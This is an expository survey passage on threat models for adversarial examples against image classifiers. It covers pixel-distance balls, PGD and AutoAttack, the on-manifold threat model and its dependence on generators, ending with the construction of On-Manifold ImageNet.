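# On-manifold and neural perceptual threat models for adversarial examples: what each assumes and what dropping the manifold constraint costs

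## What does a threat model fix, and why look beyond pixel distances?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. The classifier is usually a neural network that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have known of this weakness for more than a decade and have not removed it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly. When an attacker may change each pixel by an amount that people hardly notice, its accuracy falls to zero.

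Whether an altered image counts as an adversarial example depends on which alterations the attacker may make. The set of permitted images is called the threat model. For most of the field's history, that set has been a ball, meaning all images within a small numerical distance of the original. From 2018 onwards, researchers proposed two alternatives. The on-manifold threat model permits only images that the process behind the data could have produced, such as another plausible photograph of the same dog. The neural perceptual threat model permits every image that is close to the original under a neural network's measure of similarity. Both are responses to shortcomings of the ball, and both reuse the training method developed for it.

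### Pixel balls

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the threat model as the feasible set of the attack. Take an image $x$ with correct label $c$, a distance $d$ and a budget $\varepsilon$. The set is

$$\{\, z \in [0,1]^n : d(x,z) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

and $z$ is an adversarial example if it belongs to this set and the classifier's highest-scoring label for it is not $c$. An image here is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. A picture from ImageNet, the standard dataset of larger photographs, has 150,528 at the usual resolution.

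Two distances dominate the literature. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number, and the $L_2$ distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, the usual $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255 and a common $L_2$ budget is 0.5, and neither of these balls contains the other. Image files store each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the $L_\infty$ budget lets every channel of every pixel move by up to 8 levels. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. An attacker who uses this full budget everywhere moves the image an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, well outside the $L_2$ ball. An attacker who uses the whole $L_2$ budget on one number can shift it by 127 levels, which puts the image outside the $L_\infty$ ball.

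### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training fits a classifier to the worst images in the threat model instead of the original ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that the field still uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse) and $S$ the set of permitted changes. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that makes the loss largest. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images.

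Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$. For an $L_\infty$ ball, add $\alpha$ to every number with a positive gradient and subtract it from every number with a negative one. For an $L_2$ ball, step along the gradient itself.
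4. If the step has left the ball, project, meaning replace the point with the nearest point inside.
5. Return to step 2, a fixed number of times.

The fourth step is a single line of arithmetic for both balls. For $L_\infty$, clip each number of the candidate $z$ to the range from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$. For $L_2$, shrink the whole change until its length fits:

$$z \;\leftarrow\; x + (z-x)\cdot\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert z-x\rVert_2}\right)$$

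A further clip to the range from 0 to 1 keeps the image valid. Simple projection matters because training repeats it at every step, for every image, on every pass through the data, so a projection that needed its own optimisation would multiply the computation required. This simplicity is peculiar to these sets. Even within the same family, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, judged projection onto the $L_1$ ball (which limits the sum of absolute changes) difficult enough to replace PGD with another algorithm. When a neural network defines the boundary of the set, there is no closed formula for the nearest point.

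On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven PGD steps of 2 levels each inside a ball of radius 8 levels. Its accuracy on unaltered test images, called clean accuracy, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Adversarial training nearly always lowers clean accuracy. Against a 20-step version of the attack, the network's accuracy was 45.8%.

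### An attack is not a threat model

PGD is an algorithm that searches the ball, which is a set of images. The two are easy to confuse because papers say "$L_\infty$ attacks" when they mean some algorithm that searches the $L_\infty$ ball. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly along with every image in the surrounding set. Since no one can check the whole set, experimenters run an attack and count the images on which it fails. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better algorithm might succeed where this one failed.

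Mądry and colleagues had some grounds for trusting PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that a network which resists PGD would resist any attack that uses only gradients. Croce and Hein then showed how the standard version can fail. Its fixed step size is often a poor choice, and its usual loss function can produce gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, this happened for almost every pixel value, and PGD achieved very little until they rescaled the network's outputs.

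Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but a couple of cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of the models it was lower by more than 10%. Those defences had resisted particular attacks, but not every perturbation the threat model allows.

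AutoAttack is now the standard test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The best on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best on ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, has 78.80% and 62.12%. The gain since 2017 is larger than these figures suggest, because the old 45.8% was measured with PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Adversarially trained models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points depending on dataset and budget. Progress on the leaderboard also seems to have slowed, since its newest entry dates from 2024.

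The 2017 recipe has barely changed. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses ImageNet classifiers trained with three-step PGD at 4/255. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes a task on $L_\infty$ adversarial training, with PGD training as a baseline. Some researchers train for other balls or for several together, and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) evaluates a classifier trained on the union of the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ balls. All of these balls are still defined by distances between pixel values.

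### What pixel distances leave out

The ball is a poor stand-in for "looks the same to a person". *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple counterexample. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel puts it at a large $L_2$ distance from the original, although nobody would see a difference. Brightness works the same way. Darkening a whole picture by a tenth lowers a channel value of 200 to 180, a change of 20 levels, while the usual $L_\infty$ ball permits 8.

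Enlarging the pixel ball does not help much. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) explain in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker in this ball can change every pixel value independently, so the budget must stay small to keep noise from obscuring the image. Changes that alter related pixels in the same way can be much larger before people notice them.

This is also why a defence tuned to one ball can fail elsewhere. The min-max formula contains losses only at points inside $S$, so training lowers the loss there but does not constrain it elsewhere. A network can therefore be stable under faint noise and still fail when the image is slightly bent. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances that different kinds of attack produce and found that they vary enormously, so a ball wide enough to cover them all would be too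 wide to train on successfully. Training on several threat models together is possible, but they report that it usually reduces robustness to each somewhat, and it cannot cover an attack the designer did not think of. Kang and colleagues found in a large comparison that robustness to the $L_\infty$ ball carries over poorly to other kinds of attack.

A fairer test of a defence is therefore an unseen attack, one from a threat model that its training did not use. These are the ones that recur in the literature on the two newer threat models:

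- StAdv, from Xiao and colleagues, moves pixels instead of recolouring them. It gives each pixel a small displacement, fills in the new image by interpolation, and penalises neighbouring pixels for moving differently, so that the picture bends smoothly.
- Elastic is a relative of StAdv that Kang and colleagues adapted for large images. It smooths a field of displacements with a blur and caps the size of the underlying movements.
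- ReColorAdv, from Laidlaw and Feizi, passes the colour of every pixel through one and the same function. All pixels of a given red turn the same lighter red, and similar colours have to shift in similar ways.
- JPEG, from Kang and colleagues like the remaining three, alters the image in the frequency representation that JPEG compression uses. The attack runs PGD on the frequency coefficients and then converts the result back to pixels.
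- Fog lays a fog-like haze over the picture, using an algorithm that normally renders random fog but choosing its parameters to do the most damage.
- Snow covers small scattered regions with flakes and optimises their intensity and direction.
- Gabor overlays a striped, textured noise and optimises properties such as the orientation of the stripes.

The last three can be plainly visible at large budgets. They qualify because a person would still give the picture its original label, which is a looser condition than being imperceptible.

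ReColorAdv is also an early example of an attack without an easy projection. Clipping is enough to enforce its cap on each colour's shift, but Laidlaw and Feizi found the smoothness requirement hard to enforce directly. They moved it into the objective as a penalty, so the attack trades smoothness against success rather than ruling out rough colour changes. Replacing a constrained problem with an easier approximate one in this way is called a relaxation.

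Averaging accuracy over several attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose that one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another fools it on images 5 to 8. The separate accuracies are 50% and 60%, but the classifier gets only images 9 and 10 right under both attacks. Its union accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under every attack in the set, is 20%. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single accuracy, and it is the relevant measure when the attacker can choose which attack to use. Laidlaw and colleagues report it alongside the mean accuracy over unseen attacks, which shows how broadly the robustness extends but can hide a severe weakness to one attack. Both figures depend on the attacks in the set and on their budgets, so union accuracies from different papers are rarely comparable.

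### Generators

The attacks above all start from the pixels of a given image. Images can also be described using a generator, a network $G$ that turns a vector of numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image $G(z)$. In most designs, the code is far shorter than the image. There is some reason to think a short code could suffice. By one estimate from Salvatore and colleagues, the natural images of a single CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions, compared with the 3,072 pixel values in each image, although their method tends to underestimate the number of dimensions.

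Three kinds of generator matter here. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains $G$ against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. It can produce sharp images, but it has no built-in way to find the code of an existing photograph. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder, which compresses an image into a range of likely codes, together with a decoder, which rebuilds the image from one of them. It can therefore go from image to code and back, though only approximately. A normalizing flow is built entirely from invertible steps, so each image has a single code that the flow can recover exactly, but the code must have as many dimensions as the image.

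## Which inputs does the on-manifold threat model allow?

The on-manifold threat model allows images that lie on the data manifold and keep the true label of the original. The data manifold is the lower-dimensional set of images that the data-generating process can produce. The threat model is based on the idea that an attacker can use a generator to change an image's latent code instead of its pixels. If the generator produces only plausible images, the attacker's images will be plausible too.

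The definition comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Write $p$ for the data distribution and $f$ for the classifier. An altered version $\tilde x$ of an image $x$ with label $y$ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \;\text{ for every other label } y'.$$

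Here $p(y \mid \tilde x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the true label of $\tilde x$. The classifier mislabels the image, but someone who knew the data distribution perfectly would still give it the original label. $p(y \mid \tilde x)$ has a value only for images that the distribution can produce, and Stutz and colleagues restrict the definition to these, so the manifold constraint applies even though the manifold does not appear in the formula. If the background pixels in a dataset of handwritten digits are always black, a 5 with faint noise in its background falls outside the threat model, however readable it is.

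The definition also doesn't limit how far an altered input can be from the original, so two very different 5s can both count as altered versions of the same original. Any limit on distance has to come from the attack.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an "image" is two numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$, and the data always have $x_2 = 0$. The manifold is then the horizontal axis, and the generator is $G(z) = (z, 0)$. The true label is the sign of $z$, and the classifier outputs the sign of $x_1 + 10x_2$. On the axis these are equal, so the classifier labels every possible data point correctly and no on-manifold adversarial example exists at any distance.

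An attacker who may leave the axis can flip the classifier's output with a small perturbation. At $(1, 0)$ the score is 1, and it rises fastest in the direction $(1, 10)$, so the shortest path to a score of zero runs the opposite way, to about $(0.990, -0.099)$. This path is almost entirely vertical and has length $1/\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.0995$. Any further step in the same direction flips the output. An attacker confined to the axis would have to travel a distance of 1, about ten times as far, to reach a score of zero, and the true label changes at that same point.

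This happens because the decision boundary, the line where the score is zero, crosses the axis at less than 6 degrees and so stays close to the data for a long way. Test data cannot show this because every test point lies on the axis.

### Searching the latent space

The attack that Stutz and colleagues use is PGD with the latent code in place of the pixels. If $z$ is the code of $x$, it looks for

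$$\max_{\lVert \zeta \rVert_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(G(z + \zeta)),\, y\big),$$

where $\zeta$ is the change to the code and $\eta$ the largest change to any one of its numbers. The permitted codes form a box around $z$.

The attack follows the steps of PGD in an $L_\infty$ pixel ball, but after computing the loss on the generated image $G(z + \zeta)$, it passes the gradient back through the generator as well as the classifier. This gives the direction in latent space that raises the loss fastest. The attack stops when the predicted label changes, or after 40 steps. Stutz and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.3 and restart the search five times. The attack needs no projection onto the manifold, because every image $G$ generates is already in the generator's range.

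By the chain rule, the latent gradient is $J^\top \nabla_x L$, where the matrix $J$ records how each pixel responds to each number in the code. Multiplying by $J^\top$ removes the part of the pixel gradient that points off the manifold, so the attack can't exploit it. In the two-dimensional example, $J$ is the column $(1, 0)$, so the score's gradient of $(1, 10)$ becomes the single number 1, which leaves out the steep direction that made the classifier so fragile.

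### Keeping the true label

The true label can change within a box in latent space. In the example, an attack that starts at $z = 1$ with a budget of 1.5 can reach $z = -0.2$, where the classifier outputs $-1$. This counts as a success because the original label was $+1$, but the true label at $-0.2$ is $-1$, so the classifier is right.

With pixel balls, researchers avoid the problem by choosing a budget too small to change the label a person would give. A short step in latent space can still change the label, for example from 5 to 6, so Stutz and colleagues train a separate generator for each class. A generator trained only on 5s produces only 5s, so every code in the box yields an image with the right label. In the example, a generator for the positive class would produce only points with $z > 0$, which would eliminate the false success.

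They also tried a single generator for all classes and cut the latent budget from 0.3 to 0.1 to compensate. Some of the resulting images still crossed into another class, and training on them gave slightly lower test accuracy than ordinary training. A smaller budget is evidently a poor substitute for class-specific generation. But class-specific generation needs labelled data, which Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023) count as a limitation in *OMG-ATTACK*. The guarantee that an image keeps its class also depends on the quality of the generator, which may well produce a bad 5 that looks like a 6.

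The label condition also affects theoretical results. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues constructed a dataset on which, they argued, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Their attacker moves a feature from the value typical of one class to the value typical of the other. Stutz and colleagues analyze a case where the altered point most probably belongs to the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. They acknowledge that a different definition of an adversarial example could change this conclusion.

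### Earlier searches among plausible images

Three papers had already looked for errors among plausible images, each with its own way of settling the true label.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known by its earlier title *Adversarial Spheres*, uses points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 and labels each point by the sphere it lies on. The attack runs PGD and rescales the point to its original radius after every step, so the point stays on the manifold and its true label cannot change.

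*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) searches for two latent codes whose images are nearly identical in pixels but which the classifier treats very differently. The method needs no true label, since two nearly identical images should receive the same answer. Combining training on such pairs with ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) under $L_2$ attacks of size 1.5 to 96.26%, from a previous best of 91.88%. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that if the generator approximates real images badly, the permitted distance between the two images has to grow, and the classifier then guards against differences that do not matter.

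Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, relied on people to judge which images were valid. They used a GAN that draws a requested class, started from a random code rather than a real photograph, and searched nearby for an image that fools the classifier. A second, auxiliary classifier had to still recognise the requested class. This is a weak safeguard because, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, an image that passes this check may still not look realistic to a human. Song and colleagues therefore gave each image to five crowd workers and took the majority vote.

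This attack was tested on two MNIST classifiers with mathematical guarantees. Within a perturbation size of 0.1, no attack can succeed on more than 35.0% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. The generated images succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. Both guarantees still hold because the generated images lie outside the perturbation range that the guarantees cover. The results also depend heavily on the generator. For the digit 1, people confirmed that only 48.3% and 57.3% of the generated images showed a 1.

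### Four datasets, one with a known manifold

Gilmer and colleagues knew their manifold exactly, but their data were points on spheres rather than images. Stutz and colleagues wanted images with an exactly known manifold, so they built a dataset named FONTS. It contains 1.12 million images of 28 × 28 pixels, showing the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with 112 random combinations of shift, shear, scaling and rotation for each letter in each typeface. The latent code consists of the letter, the typeface and six numbers for the transformation. The program that draws the letters is a perfect generator, and it is differentiable, so the latent attack can compute gradients through it.

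They added three datasets whose manifolds are unknown: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces, which the classifier sorts into male and female). For each class they trained a VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder with a GAN's discriminator added to penalise unrealistic output. It encodes each image as ten numbers.

The classifiers were small convolutional networks trained on 250 to 40,000 images. The researchers varied test error by changing the amount of training data, keeping the architecture and training method fixed. They attacked each network in latent space and in pixel space, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. That budget is about 76 levels out of 255, far more than the 8 levels usual on CIFAR-10, but common for simple black-and-white pictures. The success rate is the share of correctly classified test images that an attack makes the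 network misclassify.

On-manifold examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. The pixel attack added seemingly random noise, while the latent attack removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On CelebA, where the VAE-GANs performed poorly, most of the images were not very realistic.

### Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold

On FONTS, the pixel attack leaves the manifold almost at right angles. For each ordinary adversarial example, Stutz and colleagues searched for the transformation of the same letter and typeface closest to it in $L_2$ distance. They almost always got the original test image back, so the distance from the adversarial example to the manifold was about equal to the length of the whole perturbation. The same happens in the two-dimensional example, where the nearest point on the axis to $(0.990, -0.099)$ is $(0.990, 0)$, very near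 the starting point.

For EMNIST they had to approximate the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours, and they again found that adversarial perturbations leave the manifold nearly at right angles. Taken alone, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because random noise does the same. An EMNIST image has 784 pixels, and a random direction in 784 dimensions keeps about 97% of its length after one removes the part that lies in a given 50-dimensional space.

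The supplement to the paper gives a better reason to expect this of adversarial noise in particular. If training has succeeded and the loss is about the same everywhere on the manifold near $x$, then moving from $x$ to a neighbour $x'$ on the manifold leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along $x' - x$. As $x'$ approaches $x$, these differences become the directions tangent to the manifold. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows it moves directly off the manifold.

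*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) gives more direct evidence. They approximated the manifolds of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part alone almost changed the predicted class, while the part along the manifold barely moved the classifier's scores. When they forced PGD to stay on the manifold, it needed much larger changes, and on the smaller datasets these had a visible meaning. For example, to make the classifier label an aeroplane as a bird, the attack recoloured the plane and shortened its wings. A large enough change of this kind would alter the true label, which class-specific generators are meant to prevent.

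A later paper, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022; a different group from the one behind StAdv), confined an $L_2$ attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 500 of the 3,072 possible directions. Accuracy fell to 12% when these were the directions in which the images of a class vary most, and to 22% when they were the directions in which the images vary least. Changes along the directions in which the data vary most can evidently fool a network. But 500 is far more than the roughly 20 dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for a CIFAR-10 class, and much of that 500-dimensional space probably lies off the manifold.

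### Test error and on-manifold training

As the number of training images grew, test error and the success rate of the latent attack both fell. The relationship between them was strong on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs' images resemble real mistakes less closely. The pixel attack's success rate hardly depended on test error, except for adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues saw the same pattern with other attacks and larger architectures.

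They concluded that hard on-manifold images should make good training data. On-manifold adversarial training (OM-AT) replaces each training image with the worst one that the latent attack can find:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \max_{\lVert \zeta \rVert_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\, G(z_n + \zeta),\, y_n\big).$$

OM-AT with the true generator lowered test error considerably on FONTS, especially when training images were scarce, and a learned VAE-GAN preserved this benefit. The gain was smaller but still significant on EMNIST, and it dwindled on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, in line with how hard each dataset is to model. Stutz and colleagues then dropped the learned generator and let the attack choose a shift, shear, scaling and rotation of the real image. This restored the gain on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and it worked better than random transformations. The weaker results were therefore due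 to the learned generators, not to the principle of training on hard on-manifold images.

Ordinary adversarial training had the opposite effect on FONTS, needing roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images as normal training to reach the same accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the network having to learn off-manifold noise patterns as well as its actual task.

In later experiments, too, the gain depended on the generator. Xiao and colleagues ran latent adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with label-conditioned generators, and clean accuracy fell from 91.80% to 78.93%, slightly below the 80.72% they got from ordinary adversarial training. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, however, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) found that latent adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 74.72% to 78.10% on ImageNet pictures remade to lie exactly in a generator's range.

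### Is on-manifold robustness just generalisation?

Stutz and colleagues make the stronger claim that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization". They reason that an on-manifold adversarial example is an input the data distribution can produce, so it is a test error that nobody has sampled yet. This is correct in the limit, because a classifier that labels the whole manifold correctly has no on-manifold adversarial examples, as in the two-dimensional case.

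Unless a classifier is perfect on the manifold, low test error doesn't guarantee on-manifold robustness. Test error measures how much of the manifold the classifier gets wrong, while on-manifold robustness depends on how near those errors are to a typical image. In high dimensions, even a tiny error region can be near almost every image on the manifold.

A network can classify every test point correctly and still have adversarial examples on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points from the spheres dataset in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. Their attack still found misclassified points on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

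Gilmer and colleagues also proved that this is unavoidable on the spheres. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $n = 500$ and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 0.10. With one error in a million it gives about 0.21. Reducing the errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance. In one sense the theorem favours Stutz and colleagues, because on this dataset fewer errors are the only route to substantially more robustness. But the rate of exchange is so poor that a good test score promises very little.

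The result has limits. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that a model with built-in indifference to rotation would make no errors on the spheres. The bound also doesn't explain why errors lie so close to real images. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. An actual network with 0.7% error had mistakes at a distance of 1.3, measured through the whole pixel space. Geometry would have allowed that network to be much more robust.

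The clearest evidence against equating on-manifold robustness with test accuracy comes from the MNIST experiments of Xiao and colleagues. Latent adversarial training raised a network's accuracy under the latent attack from 10.74% to 96.78%, while its clean accuracy fell slightly, from 98.82% to 98.63%. Stutz and colleagues established a correlation between the two among networks that differ only in how much data they were trained on. That correlation does not carry over to networks trained in different ways, so on-manifold robustness has to be measured separately.

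### Later attacks and looser constraints

Newer attacks tend to be less strict about the manifold, the label or both. Bar Tal and colleagues train a network to output a perturbation directly, without a latent code, and use a GAN discriminator to penalise altered images that do not resemble the dataset. The altered image may lie on the manifold of any class, so only a cap on the perturbation's size protects the label.

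Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have since become the usual generators. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) credits DiffAttack as the first method to use them, which it does by perturbing the latent code. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips the diffusion steps and optimises the latent code of a pretrained diffusion model's VAE to fool networks the attacker cannot access. The VAE tends to produce smooth, coherent changes, but unlike a class-specific generator it does not tie the image to one label, so human judgement is still needed. *SCOOTER* (2025) collects 50 annotations for each of three diffusion-based attacks.

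Some attacks fix the label explicitly. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) targets systems that draw a road map from a car's cameras. Its attack finds the latent code of a real driving scene and searches nearby for shadows and road textures that cause errors in the map, while a second input holds the road layout constant. The layout is the correct answer, so this input fixes the label, as the class-specific generator does.

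*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) starts from the limitation that a generator with $k$ latent numbers confines the attacker to at most $k$ dimensions. Its attack adds the difference between two generated images to the original photograph, which raises the limit to $2k$. The generator may not be able to produce the resulting image, so the attack gives up strict membership of the manifold in exchange for more dimensions. How many it gains depends on how the manifold curves. It would gain none in the two-dimensional example, because the difference between two points on the axis is parallel to the axis.

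## Why does the on-manifold threat model need exact knowledge of the manifold?

An on-manifold attack searches the images that a generator can produce. The results are sure to be plausible only if these images make up the data manifold. This holds for FONTS, because the program that draws the letters also defines the data. For photographs, researchers have to learn the generator from examples, and the set of images it can produce differs from the manifold. Some real images then have no exact latent code, and some generated images could never occur as data. An attack can also succeed because of a fault in the generator, even when the classifier has none.

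### A generator in the wrong place

In the two-dimensional example, the data lie on the horizontal axis and the classifier outputs the sign of $x_1 + 10x_2$, which is correct everywhere on the axis. Suppose that training produces the generator $G(z) = (z, -0.2)$ instead of $(z, 0)$. Its range is a line with the correct direction and dimension, but it lies 0.2 too low. At $z = 1$, the generated point $(1, -0.2)$ has a score of $1 - 2 = -1$, so the classifier outputs $-1$ where the label is $+1$. The same error occurs for every $z$ between 0 and 2, even if the attacker changes nothing. Someone who evaluated the classifier with this generator would therefore conclude that it gets much of the manifold wrong, although it is correct on all of the true manifold.

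The real point $(1, 0)$ has no latent code under this generator. The generator's closest output is $(1, -0.2)$, and its distance from the real point is twice the length of the shortest perturbation that fools the classifier. An attack that starts from this output's code tests a neighbour of the real point, so the result need not hold for the point itself. The mismatch also affects training. A classifier trained only on generated points could learn the sign of $x_1 + 10x_2 + 2$, which correctly labels every point on the generator's line but mislabels $(-1, 0)$, on the true line, as positive.

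Under the threat model's definition, generated images outside the true manifold have no correct label. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that the on-manifold examples from their VAE-GANs are not always on the true manifold, and one of them is a misshapen "A". Training on such images fits the classifier to inputs it will never receive, which is consistent with the smaller gains from on-manifold training where the VAE-GANs were poor.

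An attacker who searches the latent space can also greatly amplify the effect of a small generator error. Suppose the generator wobbles around the true line but stays within 0.1 of it, with $G(z) = (z,\, 0.1\sin 20z)$. At $z = 1$ the classifier is right, with a score of about 1.91. Lowering $z$ to 0.88 gives the point $(0.88, -0.095)$, whose score is about $-0.07$. A latent change of 0.12 has therefore flipped the output, whereas the exact generator would have required a change of 1. The latent gradient at $z = 1$ is about 9.2 instead of 1, because the wobble tilts the generator's range towards the direction in which the classifier is fragile. The attack succeeds because of the generator's error, but its result looks the same as a weakness in the classifier.

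The accuracy a generator needs therefore depends on the classifier. A constant vertical error of less than 0.1 would leave the point at $z = 1$ correctly labelled, and no vertical error would affect a classifier that ignored $x_2$. Ordinary image classifiers are sensitive to faint noise, so they resemble the fragile classifier more than the one that ignores $x_2$. The latent attack searches for the codes where the generator's errors do the most damage, even though those errors are not designed to do any.

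### What exactness means

Lin and colleagues wanted to study on-manifold training without this complication, because the effect of a mismatch between the true and the learned manifold is hard to quantify. They write $\mathcal{M}$ for the lower-dimensional set that contains the data, and $\bar{\mathcal{M}}$ for the set of images that a generator $G$ produces from normally distributed codes. The manifold information is exact when there is a generator for which

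$$\mathcal{M} = \bar{\mathcal{M}}.$$

The equation holds only if every image in the data has a code and every code gives an image that the data-generating process could produce. The misplaced generator meets neither condition. In practice, the researcher must also have the generator to run an attack, not just know that a suitable one exists.

Even when the manifold is known exactly, on-manifold robustness is always measured relative to a particular generator, because the generator determines how far a given latent budget can move a point. For example, the generators $(z, 0)$ and $(10z, 0)$ have the same range, so both are exact, but a latent change of 0.3 moves a point by 0.3 with the first and by 3 with the second.

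Knowing the generative process also lets the experimenter check labels. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses a synthetic task with a fully known, differentiable generative process and recomputes the true label after each latent attack. Larger attacks changed the true label more often. With a learned generator, nobody could have separated these cases from real mistakes by the classifier.

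### A dataset made to fit its generator

Nobody has an exact generator for photographs, so Lin and colleagues changed the data instead. They built On-Manifold ImageNet (OM-ImageNet) in four steps:

1. Take Mixed-10, a collection of ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes, and divide it into 69,480 training and 7,200 test images.
2. Train a StyleGAN, a type of GAN known for realistic images, on Mixed-10 photographs at 256 × 256 pixels.
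3. For each photograph $x_i$, search for the code $w_i$ whose image comes closest to it. This is called projecting the photograph onto the generator's range.
4. Replace each photograph with its projection $g(w_i)$ and keep the original label.

The search in the third step minimises

$$\text{LPIPS}(g(w), x_i) + \lVert g(w) - x_i \rVert_1,$$

where the second term adds up the absolute differences between pixel values, and LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the two images by the activations they cause in a neural network. Lin and colleagues chose LPIPS because it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. LPIPS is also the usual distance in the neural perceptual threat model, which needs no manifold at all. The leading test bed for exact manifold information thus relies on a perceptual distance to decide which point on the manifold stands for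 which photograph.

They did not attempt the whole of ImageNet. Even the largest GANs of the time, Lin and colleagues explain, could not match its diversity.

The first part of a StyleGAN turns a code of 512 numbers into a "style code", and the second part, $g$, turns the style code into an image. In the published version, Lin and colleagues search an extended latent space, where each layer of $g$ can receive a different style code, because photographs are easier to match there. At this resolution a standard StyleGAN has 14 such layers, so the extended code has 7,168 numbers.

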